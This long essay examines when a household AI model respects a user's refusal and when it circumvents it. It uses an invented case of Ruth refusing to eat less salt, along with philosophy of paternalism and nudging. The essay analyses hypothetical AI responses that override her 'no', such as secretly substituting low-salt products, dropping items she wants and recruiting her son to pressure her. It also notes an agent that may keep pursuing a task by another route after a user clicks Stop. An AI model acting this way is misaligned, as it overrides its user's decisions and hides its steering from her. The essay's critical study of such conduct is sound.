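# Respecting a Refusal While Changing the Refuser's Surroundings: When an AI Accommodates a "No" and When It Circumvents It

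## A refusal, and what can be changed around it

AI assistants now order groceries, keep calendars and run household devices. When a user turns down an assistant's suggestion, the assistant can stop asking but still change what is in her fridge, on her screen or in her calendar so that the thing she refused happens anyway. Some of these changes look like ordinary help and others look like ways to get around her refusal, and the question is what separates the two.

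Gemini Spark, Google's agent for carrying out tasks in the background, is a small real example. A user who sees it browsing the web can click Stop. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Gemini then tries to work out how to continue the task, and may open a separate browser on a remote computer, switch to another tool, or give up. A different Stop button cancels the task itself. Suppose the agent was booking a restaurant and switched to the remote browser. Whether this helps the user depends on why she clicked. If she did not want the agent in her own browser, where she is signed in to her accounts, the remote browser solves her problem. If she no longer wanted the booking, the agent is still pursuing it by another route, although Google also designed it to ask before it submits a form or pays for anything.

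### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is a communicated "no" from a person entitled to decide the matter. A man can refuse to let an assistant move his dental appointment, but if he objects to the time of a colleague's appointment, he is only giving an opinion, which the colleague may ignore. A "no" counts as a refusal even if it isn't obeyed. If the assistant moves the man's appointment anyway, it has overridden his refusal.

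A dislike, unlike a refusal, is a fact about a person's tastes, which an assistant might guess from old orders without being told. People often agree to things they dislike and refuse things they would enjoy. Silence is even weaker evidence, since an unanswered suggestion may mean no or may mean that the person didn't see it. "Not now" is only about timing, and it allows the question to be asked again later. Software does not always distinguish these cases. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026), a study of the code of twelve open-source agent projects, describes a companion app that treats a long silence as a reason to make contact. It also describes an assistant that uses a language model to judge whether a reply was a refusal, and so could misread "maybe later" in either direction.

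A plain refusal, unlike "not now", has no time limit. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a study of chatbots' replies to people with suicidal thoughts who decline to contact anyone else, codes a refusal as lasting for the rest of the conversation, even if the topic changes. A household assistant works for months or years, and its conversations have no clear end. The natural extension is that a refusal stands until the person withdraws it, which makes it important to know what counts as withdrawal.

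### Changing things without speaking

A person's surroundings are everything outside her mind that shapes a choice: options, costs, defaults, objects, information on display and other people. Research on behaviour change groups people with physical things in a broadly similar way. In *Behaviour change strategies for reducing blood pressure-related disease burden*, "opportunity" covers the factors outside the individual that make a behaviour possible or prompt it. *Influences on NHS Health Check behaviours*, a systematic review, lists "restructuring the social environment" beside restructuring the physical one, and defines both as making the wanted behaviour easier or putting up barriers to the unwanted one.

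Choice architecture, a narrower idea, is the way options are arranged and presented to the person choosing. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2014) observe in *Choice Architecture* that people always choose in some environment and never notice many of its features. They call whoever creates that environment a choice architect. Defaults come first on their list of the architect's tools, which also includes feedback and incentives. They want architects to nudge people towards choices that are better by those people's own judgment, which means steering them predictably without removing options or much altering their costs. The condition that a choice be better by the person's own judgment becomes awkward after a refusal, because she has just given her own view.

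*Self++* (2026), a framework for AI in extended reality, makes the AI a choice architect. The system adjusts how noticeable an option is, or how much effort it takes to choose, and leaves the choice to the user. As safeguards, the system must disclose that a nudge comes from it, let the user opt out, and get consent when the stakes are high.

Commercial assistants already have the capabilities this requires. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. Amazon says Alexa+ can control smart-home devices, make appointments and order groceries. According to an October 2026 Amazon update, the company's shopping assistant can add goods to a customer's cart on a recurring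 schedule, restock household items, change subscription deliveries, and buy a product with the default payment method once the price falls far enough. More than 300 million customers used that assistant's predecessor in 2025, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). Google's agent can reschedule or cancel calendar events and run scheduled jobs while the user is offline. Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini* gives weekly meal planning as a sample task.

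None of this is circumvention, because the customer sets these jobs up, she generally has to check out a scheduled cart herself, and Google designed its agent to ask before it makes a purchase or sends a message. But an assistant with such powers can set a default, drop a product or write to a relative without saying anything more to the person whose choice it affects.

### Ruth and the salt

The following case is invented. Ruth is an adult, well able to decide for herself what she eats. Her household AI suggests meals, places her weekly grocery order and can send messages to her family. For the sake of her health, it suggests that she eat less salt. Ruth tells it that she will not cut down on salt. Her reason might be taste, or habit, or irritation at a kitchen that tries to manage her; the case leaves this open. The AI has six possible responses:

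- OFFER: it proposes a low-salt dish that she may like.
- DEFAULT: it preselects low-salt goods in a weekly order that she can see and change.
- SUBSTITUTION: it secretly swaps her usual products for low-salt ones.
- REMOVAL: it announces that it will no longer order salty food.
- RECRUITMENT: it asks her son to press her.
- FORBEARANCE: it drops the matter and keeps the information available if she asks.

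A well-known way to sort such measures in public health is the "intervention ladder", which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics first published in 2007 and sets out in *Nuffield Council response to consultation on mandating calorie labelling*. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are doing nothing or only monitoring, giving information, enabling a choice, changing the default, offering incentives, imposing disincentives, restricting choice and eliminating choice. Higher rungs intrude more and so need a stronger justification. As an example of a changed default, the Council imagines a restaurant that serves something healthier than chips as the standard side dish but keeps chips on the menu, which is very nearly the same as Ruth's DEFAULT.

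The ladder was designed for governments and whole populations, so it only partly fits a refusal at home. It has no rung for acting through a relative. It also doesn't distinguish open measures from secret ones. Removing unhealthy ingredients from food counts as restricting choice, whether or not the eater knows. A classification of changes to Ruth's kitchen would also have to consider how much the result still depends on what she does.

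| What changes | In Ruth's kitchen | What Ruth does before she eats less salt |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle goes | A low-salt dish that tastes good turns up among the suggestions (OFFER) | Chooses it and eats it |
| A default changes | Low-salt goods are already in the basket (DEFAULT) | Leaves the order as it stands |
| A cost appears | Every salty item needs two extra confirmations | Decides the nuisance is not worth it |
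| An option goes | The AI stops ordering salty food (REMOVAL) | Does not buy it elsewhere |
| Other people come in | Her son starts asking about her diet (RECRUITMENT) | Gives way to him |
| The result comes about without any act of hers | The soup in the usual place is a different soup (SUBSTITUTION) | Nothing beyond eating as usual |

FORBEARANCE has no row because it changes nothing. Adding a cost has a row but no response of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that making an action harder than it need be, in order to discourage it, is called "sludge". REMOVAL also makes things somewhat harder for Ruth, who must now do part of her shopping herself.

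The rows also overlap, most of all when a customer doesn't check a default. In November 2026 a technology investor paid for a grocery cart to which his AI agent had added four cartons of eggs, 72 eggs in all. Eggs weren't on his shopping list, and the agent could not explain the purchase, as Landymore reported in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (2026). This mistake didn't involve a refusal, and one man's screenshot doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, but he did check out with the eggs in his cart. If Ruth approves her weekly order in the same way, DEFAULT comes close to producing the result while she does nothing but tap a button, and being able to change the order protects her only in the weeks when she checks it.

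### Two rules that are too simple

A rule against changing anything after a refusal would forbid much of the care that hospitals give Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse transfusions of other people's blood. *What to Do When You Can't Transfuse* (Abib, Hensley and colleagues, 2026) describes how Johns Hopkins has treated more than 2,000 adults who decline transfusion by changing other parts of their care. Before an operation, doctors treat anaemia with iron and with drugs that stimulate the production of red cells. During it, a machine can collect the blood a patient loses, wash it and return it. Afterwards, staff draw blood for tests into smaller tubes, which can cut the amount lost to testing by up to 90 per cent. Each patient completes a checklist of the products and procedures they will accept, and can revise it at any time. About 95 per cent of the Jehovah's Witnesses accept the blood-returning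 machine once someone has explained it, and many ask that its tubing stay connected to their own drip throughout.

Abib and colleagues report that deaths, complications and lengths of stay were comparable to or better than under standard care. The comparisons are observational and come from a single institution's own programme, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial would be. The arrangement matters more here than the outcomes. The hospital respects the refusal by changing the circumstances that would have made a transfusion necessary, and a ban on all changes would leave these patients worse off without honouring their "no" any better. The case applies only partly to Ruth, because the patients want to recover and refuse one way of doing so, whereas Ruth has turned down the goal.

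*A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) raises the related objection that the Nuffield Council's ladder treats people as most autonomous when nobody intervenes, so every step up counts as a loss of autonomy. The paper proposes a two-sided ladder on which an intervention can also increase a person's autonomy. If Ruth had wanted low-salt bread for years and never found a decent loaf, an AI that found one would add to what she can do.

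"Change nothing" is also hard to obey. When Ruth's usual soup goes out of stock, the AI must replace it or leave a gap in the basket, and either choice will affect what she eats. The AI can't avoid influencing her, but that doesn't mean it may do so however it likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with a man in a packed subway car, who can't help bumping into people but still may not bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

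The opposite rule allows any change as long as Ruth can still choose. SUBSTITUTION passes this test. Every salty soup is still on sale, Ruth can read the label on the tin, and she can order the AI to switch back or walk to the shop. She will do none of these things, because she believes she is eating the soup she has always eaten. The only effect of her refusal has been to hide the matter from her. RECRUITMENT also passes, because a son's nagging removes none of her options. A test that only counts the remaining options ignores whether Ruth knows she has a choice to make and who has been recruited to pressure her.

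### Accommodation and circumvention

Accommodation changes a person's surroundings in a way that leaves her refusal in force or answers her own reasons for it, as surgery without transfusion does. Circumvention changes her surroundings so that what she refused happens even though she has not withdrawn the refusal, as in SUBSTITUTION. The boundary between the two is disputed, and these definitions alone do not settle it.

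OFFER shows why. Suppose Ruth tries the low-salt dish, likes it, and asks for it every week, and her salt intake falls. One could argue that she withdrew her refusal for that dish by choosing it, or that she never changed her mind about salt and the AI used her tastes to reach the goal she had rejected. The answer depends largely on whether her "no" covered one means, the end itself, or any further attempt to steer her. DEFAULT raises the same difficulty, but with less evidence that Ruth withdrew her refusal, because she only left an order unchanged. REMOVAL raises a different problem. The AI hides nothing, but it answers her refusal with one of its own, and it is far from obvious that a household assistant is entitled to refuse its owner a tin of soup.

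Philosophers can explain what would make such a change wrong. It may be manipulation, usually understood as objectionable influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Or it may be domination, meaning that Ruth is subject to a power over her choices that she does not control, even if the AI never uses it. Measuring how much a preselected basket alters what people buy takes experiments rather than philosophical argument, though a large effect does not by itself make the change wrong. Formal models can be used to work out what a system with specified goals and uncertainty would do after a "no", but they are informative about real assistants only so far as the specification fits them. Observing AI agents shows whether they look for another way to reach a goal after a person refuses one. Doctors, employers and online services have had to decide where a refusal stops them. The Johns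 Hopkins checklist is one result, written for patients who can go through it line by line with a coordinator before the operation.

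## What a refusal rules out

Ruth's AI still has reasons to suggest less salt after she says no, because salt is as bad for her as it was before. There are two main views on what her refusal does change.

On one view, Ruth's "no" is evidence about what is good for her. Perhaps she enjoys salty food more than the AI had assumed, or would resent a new diet so much that the benefit to her heart wouldn't be worth it. The AI corrects its estimate and leaves her soup alone. On the other view, how much salt to eat is Ruth's decision, and she has made it. The AI can still think she would be better off with less, but it must not act on that belief.

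Both views usually lead to the same behaviour, but they differ when new evidence appears. Suppose the AI receives readings from a blood pressure monitor, and they show a rise in March. If Ruth's refusal was only evidence, the AI now has stronger evidence on the other side and may start changing her order. If it was a decision, the AI can tell her about the readings, but only she can reconsider it.

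The first view has some merit, because a person's words are an imperfect guide to what she wants. Kalle Grill points out in *Respect for what?* that someone may choose one thing, prefer another, and hold false beliefs without which she would prefer a third. He proposes respecting both choices and preferences, with some priority for preferences that are informed and coherent. But if Ruth wrongly believes that salt is harmless, the AI can tell her otherwise. Her mistake is a reason to do that, but justifying a change to her groceries takes a further argument.

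### Why a "no" is more than a weighty consideration

In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Groll defends the second view with the case of Bob, who has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. Bob understands the operation, thinks it isn't worth the risk, and refuses. Groll assumes everyone agrees that the doctor should not operate, although she may try to change Bob's mind. He then imagines a doctor who does the right thing in the wrong way. She works out what would be best for Bob, counting his wish to avoid surgery as part of his good, and concludes that this wish makes surgery the worse option for him. She tells him that she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob objects that the decision was not hers.

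Groll says that this doctor treats Bob's will as "substantially decisive", meaning that it outweighs everything else in her assessment of his good. She should have treated it as "structurally decisive", meaning that it settles what she does, and his good is irrelevant to that decision. A competent person's refusal works like an order. Groll contrasts orders with assertions. If you assert something I know is false, you give me no reason to believe it, but your order can give me a reason to comply even when I know that no good will come of it.

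The doctor did exactly what Bob wanted, so the many definitions of paternalism that require acting against another person's will don't capture what is wrong here. The same problem can arise with FORBEARANCE. If an AI drops the subject of salt because it currently estimates that dropping it is better, it has not accepted Ruth's refusal, and she can't count on it to leave her order alone next month.

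Groll says he owes the idea partly to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who used the term "exclusionary reason" for a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of Raz's examples, Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests in decisions about the boy's education. Private school fees would leave Colin unable to write his book. That is a real reason against the private school, but his promise is a reason not to act on it. Raz used exclusionary reasons to explain legitimate authority, but he also thought they were common outside the law, as Heuer (2023) notes in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*.

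In Ruth's case, the benefit to her health is an ordinary reason to buy low-salt soup, and her refusal is a reason not to act on that benefit. The AI doesn't have to pretend the benefit isn't real, so it can answer honestly if she asks. Her refusal also doesn't exclude every reason for buying a different soup. If the manufacturer recalls her usual brand because of broken glass, the AI may leave it out.

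Not everyone accepts that valid reasons can be excluded completely. Daniel Whiting argues that we cannot choose which reasons we act on, and Noam Gur accepts the concept of exclusion but denies that total exclusion is reasonable. *Antipaternalism as a Filter on Reasons* (Grill 2015) describes antipaternalism, without endorsing it, as a filter that stops a person's own good from counting as a reason for limiting her liberty. It also allows that a weaker filter might only reduce the weight of such reasons. A partial filter would make Ruth's "no" very hard to outweigh, but a bad enough blood pressure reading could still outweigh it, so she would not have the final say on her own diet.

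### Three things Ruth may have refused

Even a refusal that settles the matter rules out only what the person refused. When Ruth says she won't cut down on salt, she may be refusing a means, because she expects the food to be bland. She may be refusing the end, eating less salt, however good the food is. Or she may be refusing to have a machine steer her eating at all. The table shows which responses are compatible with each reading. A "yes" means only that the refusal doesn't rule out the response; there may be other objections to it.

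| Response | She refuses bland food | She refuses to eat less salt | She refuses to be steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFFER | Yes, if the dish isn't bland | Yes, if the AI tells her that it is low in salt | Only when she asks for ideas |
| DEFAULT | Yes, for goods that taste as good | No | No |
| SUBSTITUTION | Yes, if the new soup tastes as good, but it isn't what she ordered | No | No |
| REMOVAL | No, if mostly bland food is left | No | No |
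| RECRUITMENT | Yes, unless her son presses bland food on her | No, if he wears her down instead of persuading her | No |
| FORBEARANCE | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SUBSTITUTION shows why refusing one thing doesn't mean permitting everything else. If Ruth objects only to bland food, a swap that tastes the same doesn't go against her "no", but it does go against her grocery order, which named a particular soup.

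If she has refused the end, the AI may still argue with her, as Bob's doctor may argue with Bob, because it is asking her to decide again. The label on OFFER matters for the same reason. If the AI describes a dish as low in salt, she can accept it or turn it down knowing that, but if the AI chooses the dish for her health and leaves off the label, it reduces her salt without any new decision from her. DEFAULT has a similar fault, since it works best in the weeks when she isn't paying attention.

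Someone who refuses to be steered is turning down the AI's efforts to improve them, including its arguments. Ruth might still happily eat less salt if it were her own idea, and if she asks for a list of soups in order of salt content, the AI should give her one.

Her reasons can help show which of these she meant. "It tastes of cardboard" suggests that the problem is bland food, while "stop managing me" is clearly an objection to being managed. But people also give narrow reasons for broad refusals. A woman who answers a dinner invitation with "I'm busy on Friday" may not want to have dinner with this man on any day, in which case finding a way around the Friday conflict doesn't address her refusal. Context helps too. If she says no the first time a low-salt loaf is mentioned, she probably just doesn't want the loaf, but by the fifth suggestion in a week she probably objects to getting suggestions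 at all.

The AI could also ask Ruth, "Is it the taste, or shall I leave the subject alone?" Asking once, when she refuses, takes her a few seconds. But if the AI adds another argument for eating less salt, or repeats the question every Sunday, it is no longer just asking what her refusal covers. And if she has just said that she is tired of being managed, the AI shouldn't ask even once.

### Who bears the risk of a wrong guess

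Philosophers have written little about the scope of refusals and much more about the scope of consent. *The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty 2021) argues that the range of actions someone permits depends on evidence about how to interpret what she expressed, so her unexpressed thoughts do not settle it. Dougherty includes evidence that the other person would have found by making proper enquiries. If refusals work the same way, and a single question would have shown that Ruth minded defaults, an AI could not defend a narrow reading of her "no" by pointing out that she never mentioned them.

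Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, explains why it matters that others can observe what a person has agreed to. She imagines a world without consent, in which surgery is permissible only if the patient really and stably desires it. Arnold asks Beth to operate. His request, however sincere, is only evidence of what he desires, and if he is wrong about himself, Beth violates his rights by operating. She may well decline, since that would wrong no one. Consent lets Arnold take on that risk himself, so Beth does not wrong him even if he misjudged his desires.

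The party who wants to act still bears the risk of misreading a refusal. If the AI reads Ruth's "no" too broadly, she misses a loaf she would have liked, though under FORBEARANCE she can still ask for one. If it reads her "no" too narrowly, it does what she told it not to do, and under SUBSTITUTION she may never find out. An AI that assigns a probability to each reading would still have to account for this difference. If it still aims to reduce her salt intake, it also has a motive to choose the narrow reading.

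Reading every refusal as broadly as possible would be a mistake, though. The Jehovah's Witnesses at Johns Hopkins would have done badly if their doctors had taken "no transfusion" to mean "no treatment". Under Bolinger's argument, listeners have protection as well as speakers, because people need to be able to rely on what others plainly communicate. If Ruth says only "not that bread", she has no grounds for complaint when the AI suggests a different bread.

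### Taking over a decision by changing one's own things

An AI might accept all this but reply that it hasn't interfered with Ruth. In REMOVAL it changes only its own conduct. It tells her the truth, makes no threats, and leaves her free to buy salty soup elsewhere.

Seana Shiffrin's "Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation" (2000), as quoted in Cornell's *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, defines one person's act or omission as paternalistic towards another if it meets four conditions: (1) it aims to affect her or her sphere of legitimate agency; (2) it substitutes the first person's judgement or agency for hers; (3) it concerns her own interests or matters properly under her control; and (4) it rests on the view that the first person's judgement or agency is, or is likely to be, in some respect better than hers. The definition does not require force, deceit or a reduction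 in her liberty, and the act need not be for her benefit. Shiffrin gives the example of someone who takes over another person's question in an academic discussion because he wants to hear it put properly.

Cornell gives an example that fits the definition well. A host serves no dessert because he thinks his guests are getting fat. They had no right to dessert, he hasn't interfered with their thinking or their liberty, and they can buy a cake on the way home. But he has made a decision about their weight that wasn't his to make. If he had skipped dessert to save money, the guests would have had the same meal, but his choice would not have been paternalistic.

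Groll describes a similar case. Eleanor owns a company and considers banning trans fats from its canteen purely for her employees' good. She surveys the employees, who all object, and imposes the ban anyway. Groll expects many readers to find the ban unjustified, even though the canteen is hers and the employees can bring their own lunch. REMOVAL meets all four of Shiffrin's conditions if the AI stops ordering salty food because it thinks it knows better than Ruth what she should eat.

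Grill disagrees that substituting your judgement for someone else's is wrong in itself. Suppose you think I am too friendly towards you, and I stay friendly, partly to draw you out of your isolation. I have substituted my judgement about your good for yours, but Grill sees nothing wrong with that as long as I impose nothing on you. He cites Kant, who thought that we may refuse people things they think will make them happy if we disagree and they have no right to demand them. On this view, Eleanor's employees have a complaint only if the ban limits their liberty, and perhaps it doesn't.

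I may be as friendly as I like because my manner is my own, and Eleanor may impose her ban because the canteen is hers. But the grocery order that the AI changes is Ruth's, and so is the money. The AI can alter the order only because Ruth gave it access to carry out her choices. REMOVAL therefore seems less like Eleanor's ban than like a hired shopper taking Ruth's list and money and not buying the soup. Grill's objection is stronger when a company reduces the salt in its own meal service's recipes, since those are the company's to change. In that case, one has to choose between Grill and Shiffrin.

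Cornell thinks Shiffrin is right that paternalism is insulting but wrong to locate the insult in the motive. He compares two husbands of an overworked wife. The first gets her secretary to reschedule her Friday meetings, takes the briefcase out of her hand and pulls her off to go sailing. The second always respects her choices, but he rearranges the home office to make evening work harder, sometimes urges their daughter to ring and say she misses her, and is slow to pass on work messages. Cornell finds the second husband worse, though he uses less force and his wife can resist him more easily. He thinks paternalism is wrong when it expresses the insulting idea that the other person cannot judge well for herself. He admits that the comparison depends on the details of the marriage, but the second husband's methods are very close to what a household AI could do.

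### What a refusal cannot settle

A refusal binds other people only on matters over which the refuser has authority. Bob can refuse surgery, but Groll points out that he can't necessarily demand it, because a doctor may have reasons not to operate that have nothing to do with Bob's good. He can, however, demand that she not turn him down simply for his own good. Similarly, Ruth can decide what she eats, but not what her son serves at his own table.

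Other people may also have their own reasons for a change that the refuser dislikes. A cook who shares Ruth's meals and has high blood pressure may cook with less salt for his own sake. Groll says that Eleanor could impose her ban to cut health-care costs or, a little less clearly, because she does not want her company to contribute to unhealthy eating. Shiffrin gives a similar defence of courts that refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts. They may be refusing to take part in exploiting the weaker party, rather than protecting her from her own bad judgement.

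An AI has no health of its own to protect, so its independent reasons will usually be somebody else's, such as the needs of another person in the house or a limit set by the shop. Such a reason is easy to find after the fact. Motives can also be mixed, and Groll suggests asking how much each one contributed to the decision. He is inclined to call the ban paternalistic if concern for the employees would have been enough to produce it, even when there were other reasons, and less inclined to if that concern was necessary but not sufficient. One could ask whether a household AI would have made the same change for a customer whose health gave no cause for concern.

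Ruth may also lack the capacity to decide. Groll's example is Carl, who needs the same operation as Bob but is confused, does not understand its risks and benefits, and believes that his doctor is conspiring against him. Carl's "no" doesn't settle the matter, and someone else has to decide for him. His refusal still counts as part of his good, since forcing treatment on a frightened man can do more harm than the treatment does good. Groll also thinks that having some say over one's life can be good in itself, even for people in Carl's position. Letting Carl have his way might therefore be best for him. So the evidence view is roughly right about Carl, though it is wrong about Bob.

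Capacity is specific to a decision, so a person may be unable to manage her investments but able to choose her soup. A bad choice doesn't show that she lacks capacity. Groll notes that if it did, there would be no difference between Bob and Carl. Ruth's liking for salt therefore doesn't justify the AI in treating her as incompetent.

Emergencies are different mainly because there is no time to ask and the earlier refusal may not cover what has happened. If Ruth collapses in the kitchen, her views on salt don't affect whether the AI should call an ambulance. But danger alone doesn't cancel a refusal that does cover the case. Bob, for example, knew his life was at stake when he refused the tube.

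Groll leaves open the harder question of why it is wrong to step in when someone really is about to choose badly but has the capacity to choose well. He suggests that the wrong lies in acting on the belief that she will fail to use her judgement properly, but he says that a full answer would need an account of what is valuable about autonomy. He later appealed to competent adults' right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights*, argues that Groll appealed to the wrong right.

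### Results that the AI foresees but does not aim at

Suppose Ruth asks the AI to cut her grocery bill by a tenth. The shop's own brand of soup is cheaper than her usual one and also has much less salt. The AI knows this, switches because of the price, and shows her the new order. Although Ruth will eat less salt, neither Groll nor Shiffrin would call the switch paternalistic, because the AI isn't acting for the good of her health or replacing her judgement about it.

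Cornell doubts that the aim can make this much difference. He borrows a case from Judith Thomson in which Alfred gives his dying wife what he believes is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Alfred is a bad man, but giving her the cure is surely permissible. Cornell concludes that intentions generally bear on how we judge the agent, not on whether the act is allowed. By that reasoning, if one AI buys the own-brand soup to save money and another buys it to reduce Ruth's salt intake, either both may do it or neither may.

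This is persuasive for a single tin of soup, but a household AI orders every week, and its aim affects what it does next. When the own-brand soup sells out, the first AI will look for another cheap soup and the second for another low-salt one. Ruth therefore has good reason to care which AI she has, even in a week when both would buy the same things.

Cornell also thinks people can be paternalistic by accident. Suppose a park ranger bans climbing on some rocks to protect lichens, without thinking about the climbers, who have recently had accidents there. The climbers might plausibly call the ban paternalistic, and Cornell holds that explaining about the lichens does not necessarily remove the wrong. That seems too hard on the ranger, but Ruth will probably feel as the climbers do if she discovers the low-salt soup a month after her refusal. A note beside the item, giving the reason for the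 switch and the drop in salt, would prevent most of the trouble.

Under Grill's filter, the AI leaves the benefit to Ruth's health out of the reckoning and checks whether the switch is still worth making. Here it is, on price alone. But the filter only removes a reason for the change. It doesn't settle whether the loss of salt should count against it, which depends on what Ruth refused. If she minds only bland food, only the taste matters. If she objects to being steered, nobody has steered her. If she meant that she will not eat less salt, the cheap soup gives her what she turned down, whatever the AI's aim, and it is hard to believe that her refusal has no bearing on the choice. Neither Groll's account nor Shiffrin's settles whether it obliges the AI to keep buying the more expensive soup or only to point out the difference.

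## Nudging someone who has said no

If Ruth's AI preselects low-salt goods after she has refused to eat less salt, it can say that it hasn't forced anything on her, because she can see the order on her screen and switch back to her usual soup with one tap. A large literature defends such measures, but its standard examples involve people who have not yet said what they want.

A nudge leaves people's options open and their costs about the same, and Thaler and Sunstein (2008) add in *Nudge* that it must be easy and inexpensive to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, unlike banning junk food. A nudge may require a little effort, such as looking for the candy in a less obvious place. Sunstein (2024) also counts reminders, warnings and GPS directions as nudges.

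Thaler and Sunstein's main example is Carolyn, an invented director of school food services who finds that the order of the dishes changes what children eat. They think she should use the order to make the children better off. The children can still take the French fries, the aim is to benefit people by their own standards, and the dishes have to be in some order. But none of the children has told Carolyn not to influence what they eat.

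### The options stay open

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguish freedom, the alternatives a person can choose, from autonomy, her control over her own evaluations and deliberation. A default barely affects freedom, so pointing to the open options is a good answer to someone who complains of being forced, but it doesn't answer a complaint about autonomy. In a 2010 passage that Gingerich (2015) quotes, Hausman and Welch hold that attempts to undermine someone's control over her deliberation are on the face of it as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as open coercion.

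Schmidt and Engelen (2020), in *The ethics of nudging*, reply that removing a nudge often gives people no more control, because other irrelevant features of the situation will sway them instead. That is a fair reply when someone has no view of her own, but Ruth has one, and she reached it without the default. A low-salt default will mostly change her order in the weeks when she doesn't reconsider the matter.

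Thaler and Sunstein also say that they want to make it easy for people to go their own way, without burdening those who do. Ruth did so when she told the AI no, but if the low-salt goods return every Thursday, she has to refuse them again each week.

### Better off by her own judgement

A nudger who has never heard from someone must guess what she would judge to be good for her, and a decent guess is that she would like to be healthy. Ruth, however, has given her judgement. Anyone who defends DEFAULT as good for her by her own judgement must now argue that she will judge differently later, or that her "no" doesn't express what she really wants.

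Sunstein calls such changes of mind over time a "vexing problem" for the ethics of nudging. Suppose that after a year of low-salt soup, Ruth says she is glad of the change. Her approval is weak support for the nudge, because the nudge may have produced it, and she might have been just as glad of another year of salty soup. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, makes a similar point about pensions. Many employees have no fixed preference among retirement plans and form one when they have to choose, so they may end up better off by their own judgement whichever way the employer nudges them.

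Hausman's defence of nudging relies on rules of thumb about what is good for most people. Nobody can know whether a prominent display of healthy food benefits any particular customer, but it does little harm and probably benefits many. This reasoning works well for a cafeteria, but less well for a household AI that serves one woman and has heard her say no.

### When a refusal might be a slip

People sometimes refuse things they want on the whole. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, lists six kinds of behaviour that a nudge may aim to correct. Four are ignorance, inertia, weakness of will, and queasiness about a subject such as organ donation. In these cases the nudge brings a person's actions into line with her overall preferences. In the other two it pushes her towards something she does not believe is in her interest, either to benefit society or because most people like her would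 regret choosing otherwise. Bovens finds these two more worrying. Someone may accept that most people regret a certain choice and still correctly predict that he will not.

Ruth's refusal makes several of the milder explanations less likely. Inertia explains why people never fill in a form, but Ruth spoke up. Queasiness would have led her to avoid the subject. She may not know what salt does, but the AI can tell her, which leaves weakness of will as the remaining explanation.

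Hausman gives the example of his friend Mary, a borderline diabetic committed to a diet, who eats two helpings of chocolate mousse at a dinner party on Tuesday. On Wednesday she feels sluggish and wishes she had more self-control. Comparable evidence for Ruth would be that she told the AI in January she wanted to cut down on salt, says no only with a bag of crisps in her hand, and regrets it the next morning. If she says no on a quiet afternoon, says it again on other days and never regrets it, her refusal looks much more like a settled preference.

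Even Mary's regret isn't conclusive. Hausman allows that she may really be an epicure who has not shaken off an ascetic upbringing, in which case her judgement on Wednesday is the doubtful one. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject the idea that choices vary with context because of errors in reasoning. If they are right, the AI can't dismiss Ruth's answer at the table as a distorted version of what a perfectly rational Ruth would say.

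If Ruth leaves the low-salt goods in her basket, the AI learns almost nothing about whether she has changed her mind, because people tend to keep defaults either way. Bovens says we should hesitate to call a change of preference genuine if it disappears when the nudge does. But if Ruth keeps choosing low-salt soup after the AI has restored her old list, she has probably come to like it.

Even good evidence of a slip only gives the AI a reason to ask Ruth about it. The AI can remind her what she said in January and ask whether it still holds. If she wants help resisting her evening appetite, she can tell the AI to preselect low-salt goods, and DEFAULT would then carry out her instructions. Bovens sees little to object to when someone chooses a "nudging partner" who arranges the fridge.

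### Some arrangement is inevitable

Thaler and Sunstein's remaining defence is that there is no such thing as a neutral design. Applied to Ruth's basket, the argument runs as follows:

1. The basket must show some goods in some order.
2. Whatever it shows will affect what Ruth buys.
3. So the AI cannot avoid influencing her.
4. Influence that nobody can avoid is permissible.
5. So the AI may choose the arrangement that is best for her health.

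The first three steps are close enough to the truth. Hausman and Welch accept the fourth, in passages that *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes at length. But the fifth doesn't follow, because although the AI can't avoid influencing Ruth, it can avoid choosing an arrangement in order to make her eat less salt. Hausman and Welch argue that deliberately shaping someone's choices "imposes the will of one agent on another", even when a chance arrangement would have swayed that person just as strongly.

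In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man in a subway car can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse a deliberate shove. Hansen and Jespersen likewise argue in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that policy-makers take on responsibilities when they intervene deliberately, so one can object to a nudge while accepting that people were already being influenced before it.

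Schmidt and Engelen make a better argument in favor of nudging. Private companies design much of the choice architecture that people meet, so the alternative to a deliberate nudge is often somebody else's. If Ruth's AI shows her the supermarket's page unchanged, she may see whatever the supermarket most wants to sell. This is a good reason for the AI to offer her a list without promotions, but it doesn't permit the AI to replace them with its own health campaign.

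Leaving everything as it was just before Ruth refused would still influence what she eats, and it may not even respect her refusal. Suppose the AI began preselecting low-salt goods in January, and Ruth noticed and objected in March. The arrangement just before her refusal is the one she objected to. Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, uses the person's situation before the attempt to influence them as the baseline for deciding whether an influence has preserved their options. For Ruth, that means her December basket. The supermarket's promotions may have shaped that basket too, but going back to it at least undoes what the AI did.

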